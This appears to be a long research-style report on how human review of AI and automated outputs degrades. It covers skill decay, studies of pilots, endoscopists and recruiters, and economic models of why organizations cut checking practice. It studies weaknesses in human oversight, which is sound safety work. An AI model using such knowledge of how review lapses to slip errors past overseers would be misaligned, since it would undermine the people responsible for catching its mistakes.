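Nominal review has a d′ of zero, but review can become nearly nominal through changes that each seem reasonable. Suppose the system's error rate is 1%, the reviewer uses the best criterion for errors that rare, and other duties leave time to read only 40% of 10,000 outputs. The reviewer will catch about 14 of the 100 errors and wrongly flag about 15 correct outputs. Because nearly half the flags are correct, a manager who audits only the flags will think the reviewer is careful, even though 86 errors take effect.

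The strict case needs a further condition, usually that the reviewer lacks independent evidence. A reviewer who sees only the system's conclusion and explanation can catch a contradiction, but not a consistent conclusion that rests on a wrong fact. Access to the facts is not enough, because the students in the flight experiment had accurate gauges on the screen and still followed most of the wrong instructions. The reviewer also needs time and a reason to consult the evidence before accepting the answer.

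Even then, review can work for one kind of error and exist in name only for another. In the greenhouse gas experiment, people caught 82% of the figures with a spelling or digit error and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anybody who did not know the rules, and only 21% of people accepted it. The last two percentages come from few tables, but in those tables people flagged the correct figure more often than the errors that required knowing the rules. They were not rushing, since they spent about 55 seconds on a table whether its figure was right or wrong. They lacked the knowledge to judge that kind of error, so paying more attention would not have helped.

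## What happens to the skill when practice stops

A reviewer who has lost the ability to recognize an error won't get it back by paying closer attention. In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of how automation brings about this loss, Bainbridge considered plant operators and pilots who supervise an automatic control system and take over when it fails. Her argument has roughly five steps:

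1. Designers automate the work they know how to specify and leave people the rest, mostly watching the system and stepping in when it fails.
2. The routine work was also practice, so people lose their practice along with it.
3. Without practice, people who had the skill lose it, and people who arrive later never acquire it.
4. The cases left over are harder than average, since something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over.
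5. People are therefore least able to do the work when it matters most.

If Bainbridge's claims about practice, skill and difficulty are true, the conclusion follows. So does the further point that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators step in so rarely. But those claims are empirical, and Bainbridge supported them mainly by reasoning from earlier research. She gave no measurements of operators' skill before and after automation.

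Plenty of evidence shows that unused skills fade, but much less shows that routine cases keep people able to handle unusual ones. The argument that automation erodes this ability depends on both claims, because automating routine work would not weaken it if that work never helped maintain it. A radiologist who reads a thousand normal scans probably learns how much normal scans vary, and so which oddities matter, whereas a clerk who copies a thousand correct figures may learn nothing about the rule that makes the next one wrong.

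Bainbridge's example of manual control shows how a loss of skill leads to a loss of discrimination. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An operator who has only watched the process for a long time may have become inexperienced again. When the readings look odd, they can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or they have misjudged their own adjustment.

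Knowledge of how the plant behaves also depends on practice. Operators retrieve it quickly only if they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later operators would not have.

A reviewer who judges every AI output keeps some of the practice that an operator monitoring an automated plant loses. A radiologist who reads each scan before opening the AI's draft practises almost as much as they would without the AI. One who opens the draft first still practises checking but does less searching. Evidence from people who stopped practising altogether will probably overstate how much skill either radiologist loses.

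### How quickly unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who learned something and then neither used nor practised it. The average loss was negligible immediately after training (effect size d = −0.01) but large after more than a year (d = −1.4). This d, which is not the reviewer's d′, is the change in performance in standard deviations, so a loss of 1.4 puts the average person at about the 8th percentile of people fresh from training.

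Arthur and colleagues found that people who stopped practicing lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones, and more accuracy than speed. Both findings are bad news for reviewers, whose work is mostly cognitive and has to be accurate. But the loss was smaller on realistic tasks than on artificial ones, and smaller when people had to recognize something than when they had to recall it. Reviewing a draft is closer to recognition than writing one is, so the ability to review may outlast the ability to write.

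A later meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on skills with a motor component. People who stopped using a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Someone returning to a task may therefore work at close to their old pace but make noticeably more mistakes, which anyone measuring only throughput could miss.

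These rates don't transfer directly to professionals. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues analysed, and many of the subjects had learned tasks such as mazes or target tracking. Overlearning, which is practice beyond initial proficiency, appears to protect a skill better than anything else, and doctors or pilots with 20 years' experience have done a great deal of it. They also keep working in the same field after automation arrives.

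### Pilots who usually fly with automation

Airline pilots are a better test of Bainbridge's argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, varying which automated systems they could use and scoring how well they flew. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots' ability to read the instruments and steer by hand was mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director shows a pilot which control movements to make). Yet when they flew an arrival that way, they left the assigned course only once in 48 occasions. They did worse in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

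The thinking that goes with manual flight had held up less well. All 16 pilots had trained in navigation by radio beacon, but none still practised it without the flight computer. When asked to navigate this way, only one finished without a significant error. Seven were wrong by two nautical miles or more about where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but their errors came from failing to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

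Casner and colleagues also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings and introduced three instrument faults, which made the task closer to error-catching. The 16 pilots almost always noticed trouble, remarking that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases. But when one altimeter lagged, only 11 compared it with the others, and 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator was wrong, nine identified the problem. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 slowed until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

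Noticing a fault is enough for a reviewer who only has to stop an output, but not for one who must also find the right answer or persuade somebody that the system is wrong. The pilots' near-perfect noticing also needs some caution, because Casner and colleagues did not report how often pilots suspected healthy instruments. Without that false-alarm rate, we cannot calculate d′, the measure of how well pilots distinguished faulty instruments from healthy ones.

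The experiment can't show that automation caused the weaknesses, because Casner and colleagues tested the pilots once, with no baseline and no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. They also chose an airport most pilots didn't know and told the copilot not to point out problems, so a real crew might have done better.

Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. They suggest that whether pilots keep their skill depends on how closely they follow the flight while the computer navigates. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation could equally arise because some pilots are less attentive both when the computer navigates and when they do. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the faults no better than the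 others, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

### Three studies of colonoscopy

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence on deskilling by AI, because the same doctors perform the same examination with and without AI assistance. An endoscopist passes a camera through the colon to look for polyps, especially adenomas, which can become cancerous. Computer-aided detection software marks suspected polyps on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The software can raise this rate. In a trial of 685 patients described in *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), it was 40.4% without the software and 54.8% with it.

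*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 unaided procedures by 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. They found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced the AI aid, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it afterwards. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop of about a fifth. But the study didn't track similar endoscopists at clinics without the aid, so other changes during the same period, such as in patients or workload, could have contributed. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

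In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they had an AI aid, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Before the study, six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. Across 5,013 procedures, the researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The experienced group's rate was 28.3% before the aid and 27.2% after it, while the less experienced group's rate went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was significant. In the less experienced group, the three doctors with the lowest initial rates performed 299 of 678 procedures in the first phase but only 56 of 476 in the last, and the group's rise almost disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for differences between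 doctors. That model did not adjust for the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely.

In the third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed the aid in half of the examination rooms at a single centre in Japan and tracked detection in both the aided and unaided rooms for three years. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that the aided and unaided groups were similar. In the unaided rooms, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved, while those who had started with low rates showed no significant change.

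| Study | When doctors worked unaided | What counted as a detection | Change in unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before the aid arrived, then between aided procedures | At least one adenoma | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Before the aid arrived, then after its removal | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% to 27.2%, not significant |
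| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | Same | Same | 31.9% to 36.3%, not significant |
| Okumura and colleagues | In unaided rooms, while the aid ran in others | At least one adenoma | No decline over three years |

Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using the aid for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a temporary effect could have worn off. Such an effect is plausible because another experiment found that endoscopists move their eyes less across the screen when the aid is on. Doctors who carried this habit into unaided examinations would find fewer polyps, but they would have lost a way of searching rather than the ability to recognize a polyp. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and it might disappear after some unaided practice.

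Timing can't be the whole explanation. The Japanese centre also measured unaided detection while the aid was in use elsewhere, and found no decline. Perhaps its doctors got enough regular practice because half the rooms were permanently without the aid. Or, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, ordinary improvement over three years may have hidden a loss. The same problem affects their own less experienced group, whose later unaided procedures came on average 17 months after the earlier ones. Without similar trainees who never had the aid, nobody can tell whether there was no deskilling or whether normal learning cancelled it out.

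Doctors can also have an aid without relying on it. The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the aid than without it (26.7% against 28.3%), and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked or distrusted it. If they largely ignored it, they had little reason to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors clearly did use it, because their rate rose to 39.5% while they had it.

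The outcome measures also differ. The Norwegian measure counts only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it would miss a decline in skill if doctors became worse at finding only smaller ones. Finding those smaller lesions accounted for part of the aid's benefit in the trial that Sánchez describes. The Norwegian measure also relies on the doctor's own estimate of a polyp's size, whereas a pathologist confirms an adenoma.

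Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, also matters. Ignoring differences between individual doctors, the Norwegian comparison of experienced endoscopists had about a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall like the Polish one, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall. For the less experienced group, it would probably have missed even a five-point fall, partly because some of them performed few procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues count three of the seven doctors in this group as individually deskilled, but one of the three went from 22 detections in 96 procedures to 3 in 17, and one more detection in those 17 would have reversed that classification.

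The Polish and Norwegian results are both consistent with a modest loss of skill. In Poland, the odds of a detection after exposure were about 0.73 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.92 if about half the procedures fell in each period. For the experienced Norwegians, the ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Both intervals include a true ratio of 0.85, which would lower a detection rate of 28% to about 25%. The results also fit a loss that occurred only in Poland, and the comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

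Skill also belongs to the individual doctor, so thousands of examinations don't make up for the small number of endoscopists who performed them, 19 in Poland and 13 in Norway. The evidence so far justifies watching for deskilling in colonoscopy, but not assuming that a clinic that adopts the aid will lose a fifth of its unaided detections.

### Skills that never form

Deskilling means that someone who could once do the work unaided now does it less well. A trainee who has always had the system may never learn to do it at all. A before-and-after comparison can show deskilling, but a trainee has no earlier skill to measure, so researchers have to compare them with trainees who learned without the system.

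The results on experienced people may therefore be too reassuring about their successors. Every pilot whom Casner and colleagues tested had learned to fly on raw instruments, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots get less of that training. In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with the aid. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this improvement to last after the aid was removed, but the trial found no evidence that the doctors had learned to find more polyps on their own.

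*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar while the rest worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

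| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after removal: AI group / control | Skipped after removal: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is probably exaggerated. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve that many without being able to do fractions. All the exclusion checks together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping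 no longer was.

In all three experiments, the gap in skipping is about half the gap in solving. Some of those who skipped would have failed anyway, but a good part of the gap in solving may come from people not trying rather than being unable to solve the problem. This matters for review because a reviewer who gives up on a hard case will probably approve it. It also suggests a different remedy from retraining.

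How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But people chose how to use the AI. Those who had access to it but didn't use it solved 89%, while the control group solved 77%, although neither group had used any help. The groups scored similarly on the pretest of three easy problems, but they probably differed in motivation or in some other way that it didn't measure.

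Programming offers a case closer to a reviewer's work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomized experiments in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code that used it. On average, they didn't finish significantly faster. People read and debug when they check AI-written code, so the assistant seems to have interfered with learning the skills needed to supervise it. Liu and colleagues note that the sample was small.

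An experiment of this length can show that help reduces what people learn or how hard they try in the next few minutes, but not what happens over years of work. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a session of 10 to 15 minutes, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up or fades with daily use. So it makes no sense to multiply the six-point gap by the number of working days. People at work also have reasons to persevere that paid volunteers lack, such as colleagues, customers and the consequences of their own mistakes. But a short experiment can't capture what happens when a trainee avoids the hard part of the job for three years and is then promoted to check that work.

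Longer studies are possible. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor the students reduced the harm. Similar evidence on professional training will be harder to get because researchers need trainees who learn without AI, and such trainees may soon be scarce in some occupations.

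### From doing the work to catching errors

Most of these studies measure how well people do a task themselves. A reviewer has to judge whether somebody else's output is wrong, which is a related but different ability. People who get worse at doing a task unaided plausibly also get worse at detecting errors in it, but the studies above do not test this over a period of working with a system.

The two abilities may not decline together, since the pilots in the simulator noticed nearly every fault, including those they couldn't diagnose. But some errors, like the greenhouse gas figures that broke the reporting rules, are visible only to someone who knows how to do the work. Deskilling could therefore sharply reduce how often people catch subtle errors without affecting how often they catch obvious ones.

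In colonoscopy, doctors can get worse at finding adenomas on their own without patients being worse off while the software is running. Suppose a patient group has 100 adenomas, of which the software marks 90 and a doctor working alone finds 75. After a year with the software, the same doctor working alone finds 59, about a fifth fewer. If the software marks all 16 that the doctor no longer finds, the two together may find as many as before. If the software misses some of those 16, those adenomas now go undetected, and the doctor has become a less effective check on the software.

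To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record how many adenomas the doctors found that the software had failed to mark, and how often they rightly dismissed a mark on healthy tissue. The detection rates in the three studies include neither figure. More generally, researchers could test for the effect directly by giving reviewers outputs with known errors before and after a long period of working with the system, and comparing their results with those of similar people who had worked without it. A fall in d′ relative to the comparison group would show that working with the system had made reviewers worse at catching its errors.

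## Why people and organizations stop investing in the ability to check

Staying able to catch errors takes time. Reviewers spend time on every check, and organizations that want to keep staff in practice must give them work that a system could do faster. As the system improves, the same checking turns up fewer errors, so it may be sensible for people to check less and for organizations to provide less practice. In several economic models of this process, the ability to catch errors shrinks even though nobody is careless and everyone can foresee the effect.

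### A worker's reasons to look

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who wants to find the best of several projects. An AI system finds it with probability E. A worker can also look for it, and more effort makes them more likely to find it. They must decide how hard to look before they know whether the system has succeeded.

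If the worker and the employer want the same project, the worker's effort matters only when the system fails, which happens with probability 1 − E. A better system therefore gives the worker less reason to look. If the cost of effort rises with the square of the worker's chance of success, and a worker with no system would look hard enough to be certain of finding the project, then a worker with the system does best by looking just hard enough to succeed with probability 1 − E. The chance that at least one of them, the worker or the system, finds the project is then E + (1 − E)².

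When the system succeeds 20% of the time, the worker succeeds 80% of the time and the pair succeeds 84% of the time. If the system improves to 50%, the worker drops to 50% and the pair to 75%. The system has to reach 80% before the pair gets back to 84%.

The fall depends on how skilled the worker is. A worker who would find the project only half the time alone also searches less as the system improves, but the pair's chance of success is E + ½(1 − E)², which never falls as E rises. In this model, a better system always reduces the worker's effort, but it lowers the pair's chance of success only if the lost effort outweighs the system's improvement.

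The worker also tries at least as hard when they have the final say, and sometimes harder. Suppose the system's preferred project is worth half as much to the worker as their own favourite, the system succeeds 90% of the time, and costs are the same as before. The worker then succeeds 55% of the time if they make the final decision and 10% if the system does. If the worker agrees with the system about everything, who decides makes no difference to how hard they try.

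Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may rationally choose a less reliable system than it could have, or even one whose choices the worker dislikes, so that the worker keeps looking for the best project. But in the basic version of their model, the system either finds the best project or makes no recommendation, so the worker sometimes has to choose without a recommendation but never has to catch an error.

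Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a worker who receives a recommendation that may be wrong. The worker can follow it or spend effort checking it, which always reveals the right answer. They should check only when the chance of an error, multiplied by the value to them of a right decision, is greater than the effort of checking. If that effort is equivalent to a tenth of the value, they will follow any recommendation that is at least 90% likely to be right.

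This worker makes perfect decisions with a useless system, by checking everything, and with a perfect one, which never needs checking. With systems in between, some errors get through. The worker is behaving sensibly, given how much an error harms them. If an error does the organization ten times as much harm as it does the worker, the organization would want checks whenever the chance of an error exceeded 1%, and would have to give the worker some reason to make them.

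### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each screened 44 job applications for a software engineering post. They had to pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which candidates qualified. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

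He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practiced on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback. The figures below cover those 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI provided | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
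|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The evidence on effort is fairly strong. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI, while those with the 85% system spent no extra time. The 75% group didn't open significantly more of each application, though, so they seem to have thought for longer about much the same information.

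The evidence that the better system led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the gap was clearer but still borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results clear and striking, which is too strong for these figures, although it adds that Dell'Acqua does not recommend simply deploying worse AI. Recruiters with high-quality AI scored about two points higher than recruiters with none, a difference that could also be chance, but a popular account quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, says they made worse decisions.

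Recruiters who had the 85% accurate AI system were right 74.4% of the time. They would have done about ten points better by following it every time, so too much reliance on the AI can't be the only reason for their lower accuracy.

The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of how well recruiters told wrong recommendations from right ones. Each decision was yes or no, so overriding a recommendation was correct only when the recommendation was wrong. The figures imply that, out of 100 recommendations from the 75% system, recruiters overrode about 24 of the 25 wrong ones and 23 of the 75 right ones. With the 85% system, they overrode about 8 of the 15 wrong ones and 18 of the 85 right ones. Recruiters therefore caught about 95% of the wrong recommendations from the 75% system and 52% of those from the 85% system, with a d′ of about 2.1 and 0.8 respectively.

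This estimate assumes that each system had exactly the accuracy on the last 32 applications that recruiters had been told, and the 95% in particular is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The estimate fits the idea that people with a better system look less carefully. But the worse system may also have made more obvious mistakes, which recruiters would have caught just as easily without the extra ten seconds. Checking how recruiters without AI did on the applications each system got wrong would settle this.

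Dell'Acqua reports that the worse system's advantage came from experienced recruiters. The worse system raised their accuracy by 3.1 points, while the better system raised it by 1.0. For less experienced recruiters, the gains were 0.4 points with the worse system and 2.5 with the better one. These differences are about as large as their margins of error, so they justify another experiment but are too uncertain to guide hiring.

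### What skill is worth beside a good checker

A recruiter who is less attentive today can be more attentive tomorrow, but an organization that stops keeping its staff in practice can't recover as quickly. Gan and Gan model an organization whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker, such as a service that analyses changes to software. The checker occasionally stops working, and the staff then have to look for errors without it.

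As in the earlier example of a person and a machine with unrelated noise, the sources of evidence add up in d′ squared:

d′² = what untrained people can see + trained human skill + the checker's contribution

In the illustration, untrained people contribute 0.25. The weakest checker contributes 2.25, the intermediate one 6.25 and the strongest 16. The false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%.

Adding one unit of skill always adds one unit to d′ squared, but it catches fewer extra errors when the total is already high. If staff go from one unit of skill to two, the formula gives these gains in detection:

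| Automated checker | Detection with one unit of skill | Detection with two units | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not working | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 |
| Weakest | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 |
| Intermediate | 86.3% | 89.8% | 3.5 |
| Strongest | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 |

The extra skill is the same in every row, but the strongest checker leaves almost nothing for it to catch. Maintaining the skill costs the same whichever checker is in use. When an organization buys a better checker, the last hours of practice it used to pay for are no longer worth their cost, so it cuts them. It doesn't cut all practice straight away, because skill is still useful when the checker stops working.

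The organization in the model expects skill to fade and interruptions to occur. It bears the full cost of every missed error and chooses the combination of practice, training and errors that costs least over the long run. The illustration assumes that 15% of skill disappears each period without practice or training, and that the checker is unavailable 20% of the time, in interruptions lasting about eight periods on average.

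Gan and Gan then simulate what happens when a long period with a working checker ends, using parameters they chose for illustration rather than data from a real organization.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill kept | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
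| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the weakest checker, the staff are about as able on their own as the reviewer in the running example. With the strongest checker, they catch 99.3% of errors while it works but only 21.5% when it first fails. People with no training for the task would catch about 12.6%, so almost all the organization's own ability is gone. Anyone who judged the staff by their results with the checker running would think they had improved.

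Practice disappears before training does because the model assumes that the first hours of training cost little, while practice takes work away from a faster automated process. The organization with the strongest checker therefore still trains its staff a little but gives them no routine work to practise on. If training cost a lot and practice cost little, the order would presumably be different.

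For the same 80% uptime, the value of a first unit of skill depends on the pattern of the intermediate checker's interruptions. If they come at random and are mostly brief, that unit is worth 2.46 in the model's units of cost. If they come in long spells, it is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once an interruption has begun. Long interruptions therefore give the organization less reason to build the skill in advance and more reason to build it when it is already late.

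### Why a promise to retrain may come too late

The recovery in the last two columns is quick because, in the model, new training starts to help in the next period. Real training can take longer, and errors continue in the meantime.

Gan and Gan work through a separate example in which 10% of skill disappears each period and new training has no effect until four periods after the checker fails. Suppose the organization needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target for catching errors. If it has exactly 1 when the checker fails, it meets the target once and then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 before any help arrives. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it must start with

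1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

or about 37% more than the target itself requires. The reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took twelve periods to help, the organization would need 1/0.9¹¹, or about 3.2 times the required level.

An organization can keep less capacity to check in reserve if the interruption is sure to be short, if trainees who started earlier are due to finish during it, or if checking by hand keeps the staff in practice. But a plan to start training when the checker fails doesn't help with the decisions that people make before the training takes effect.

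### When a better checker makes skill more valuable

Better checkers reduce the incentive to keep human skill only if the checker and the skill can substitute for each other. If each makes the other more useful, that incentive may not fall. For example, a scanner that lists 40 possible flaws in a program may be worth far more to someone who can tell which are real, so an organization that buys a better version of such a scanner has a reason to keep its experts.

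Even in Gan and Gan's model, where evidence simply adds up, a weak checker can make additional human skill more valuable when the limit on false alarms is strict. Suppose reviewers may wrongly flag only 1% of right outputs. With little evidence, most wrong outputs don't look suspicious enough to flag. A weak checker's evidence brings more of them close to the threshold for flagging, where a little human skill can push them over it. If d′ squared, which measures the total evidence, is 1, one more unit of skill raises detection by about 8.8 percentage points. If a weak checker has already raised d′ squared to 2, the same unit adds about 9.5.

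The effect is small at that limit and occurs only where detection is below one half. It can't occur if the permitted false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. Even under a stricter limit, a better checker reduces investment in skill if untrained people using the existing checker already catch at least half the errors. The exception that matters in practice is therefore more likely to be a tool whose output takes expertise to interpret, a case the model leaves out.

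The model also assumes that the human and the checker make unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes overlap, as in the earlier example with correlated evidence, the incentive to keep people in practice may be even weaker.

It is not known whether organizations behave this way. Unaided detection fell in the Polish colonoscopy study, which is consistent with the model, but Gan and Gan acknowledge that neither this study nor the aviation evidence isolates the mechanism. To isolate it, researchers would have to show that a better checker led to less practice and that less practice led to worse detection.

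### When skill matters only after the AI fails

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies a firm whose AI normally outperforms its worker. Routing more work through the worker lowers the firm's output today but makes the worker better at taking over if the AI fails later.

They distinguish two ways an AI can improve. It can become more capable, producing better work when it functions, or more reliable, functioning more of the time. If workers can't change jobs, the AI's future capability doesn't affect how much skill the firm maintains today, because the worker's skill only matters when the AI isn't functioning. Greater future reliability leads the firm to maintain less skill, because it will need a worker to replace the AI less often.

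In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, the organization cuts practice when the checker gets better at its job, even if the checker fails just as often as before. The two models differ because staff in this one also contribute evidence while the checker is working, and a better checker makes that evidence less valuable.

In Singh and colleagues' model, a more reliable AI also means that the firm must involve workers more to maintain their skill, even though it has less reason to maintain it. Workers learn most from an AI that usually works but sometimes leaves them to do the job alone. With the learning and forgetting rates used in one of the paper's illustrations, the firm must involve the worker at 57% of the maximum level to keep their skill steady if the AI fails 45% of the time, and at 92% if it fails only 5% of the time.

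The model fits a worker who takes over when the machine stops better than one who reviews its output. It assumes that involving a worker less capable than the AI always pulls the result down toward the worker's level. It therefore excludes the possibility of a worker judging case by case whether to accept the AI's output, even though the committees in Shi and colleagues' experiment were right on some items that the more accurate AI got wrong.

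Workers who can change jobs take their skill with them, which complicates the firm's decision. If they care little about how much a job will teach them, the firm invests no more in their skill than it would if they couldn't leave, and usually less. In one numerical example with two identical firms, one ends up involving its workers fully and the other not at all. The firm that builds no skill earns more, 7.732 per worker against 7.465, because it can later hire people its rival has trained.

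If workers care a lot about learning, firms may use skill-building work to attract them. But this favours workers who are already close to the AI's level, whereas a firm whose workers couldn't leave would invest most in the least skilled. Competition for staff may therefore preserve skill among the strongest workers while leaving beginners with little practice.

### Lowest cost and a guaranteed minimum

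An organization that minimizes its expected cost gives less weight to less likely events. Suppose a reserve of skilled staff would catch 50 extra errors during each interruption. That is 50 errors a year if interruptions happen annually, but an average of only five a year if they happen once a decade, so the organization has much less reason to pay for the reserve. Without it, though, the same 50 errors get through during an interruption, however rare interruptions are.

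A guaranteed minimum, such as catching at least half of all errors even when the checker is down, applies no matter how rare interruptions are. It also doesn't require anyone to estimate how often interruptions will happen, which is hard for an event the organization may never have experienced.

Over a long simulated history, Gan and Gan's organization with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of all errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, however, the organization with the strongest checker misses 41.3%, and the one with the weakest misses 23.0%. The strongest checker is therefore the better choice for reducing total errors, but someone who has promised a certain level of protection during an interruption may need a larger reserve of skill before accepting it.

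The organization may be able to afford the reserve. If it starts from the same level of skill in each case, its cost per period is 1.835 with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the intermediate one and 0.701 with the strongest. Guaranteeing at least 50% detection adds nothing to the cost with the first two, because the cheapest policy already meets that level. With the strongest checker, the guarantee adds 0.106, or about 15%. The total of 0.807 is still well below the cost with either of the others, so in this example the organization could buy the strongest checker, pay for the guarantee and still save money.

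An organization has no reason to maintain a minimum ability to check that costs more than it expects to save, unless somebody requires it. It falls further short of that minimum if other people suffer part of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears the full cost of missed errors keeps 2.46 units of skill, and its staff catch 50% of errors when the checker fails. An organization that bears only 30% of the cost keeps 0.57 units, and its staff catch 23%. Making it liable for the rest would remove that difference, but even full liability would not ensure the minimum if maintaining it costs more than the organization expects to save.

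Maintaining skill is only one way to meet a minimum. During an interruption, the organization could let its staff flag more readily. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lifts detection from 21.5% to 50.6% for staff who had relied on the strongest checker, without extra training, but someone then has to handle four times as many false alarms. The organization could also keep a second checker or suspend the work until the first one is running again. If it can safely wait, it may not need a reserve of human skill.

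## Whether a system can identify its own errors

When no person judges each output, an organization must either accept the system's full error rate or find another way to separate wrong outputs from right ones. The easiest way is to use the system's own confidence, which often comes with the output and takes little extra work to obtain. Alternatively, the system can pass selected cases to a person, or the organization can test outputs by a method that doesn't depend on anyone's confidence in them.

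### Accepting only the confident outputs

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong. An organization accepts the 800 with the highest confidence scores and withholds the other 200. If the scores don't distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones, the 200 will contain about 20 errors and the 800 about 80, so the error rate among the accepted outputs is still about 10%. If 70 of the errors are among the 200, the 800 contain 30 and their error rate is 3.75%.

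To calculate the AUROC of such scores, pair every right output with every wrong one and compare their confidence:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right output has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (right outputs × wrong outputs)

Here there are 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs. If the right output has the higher confidence in 67,500 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.75.

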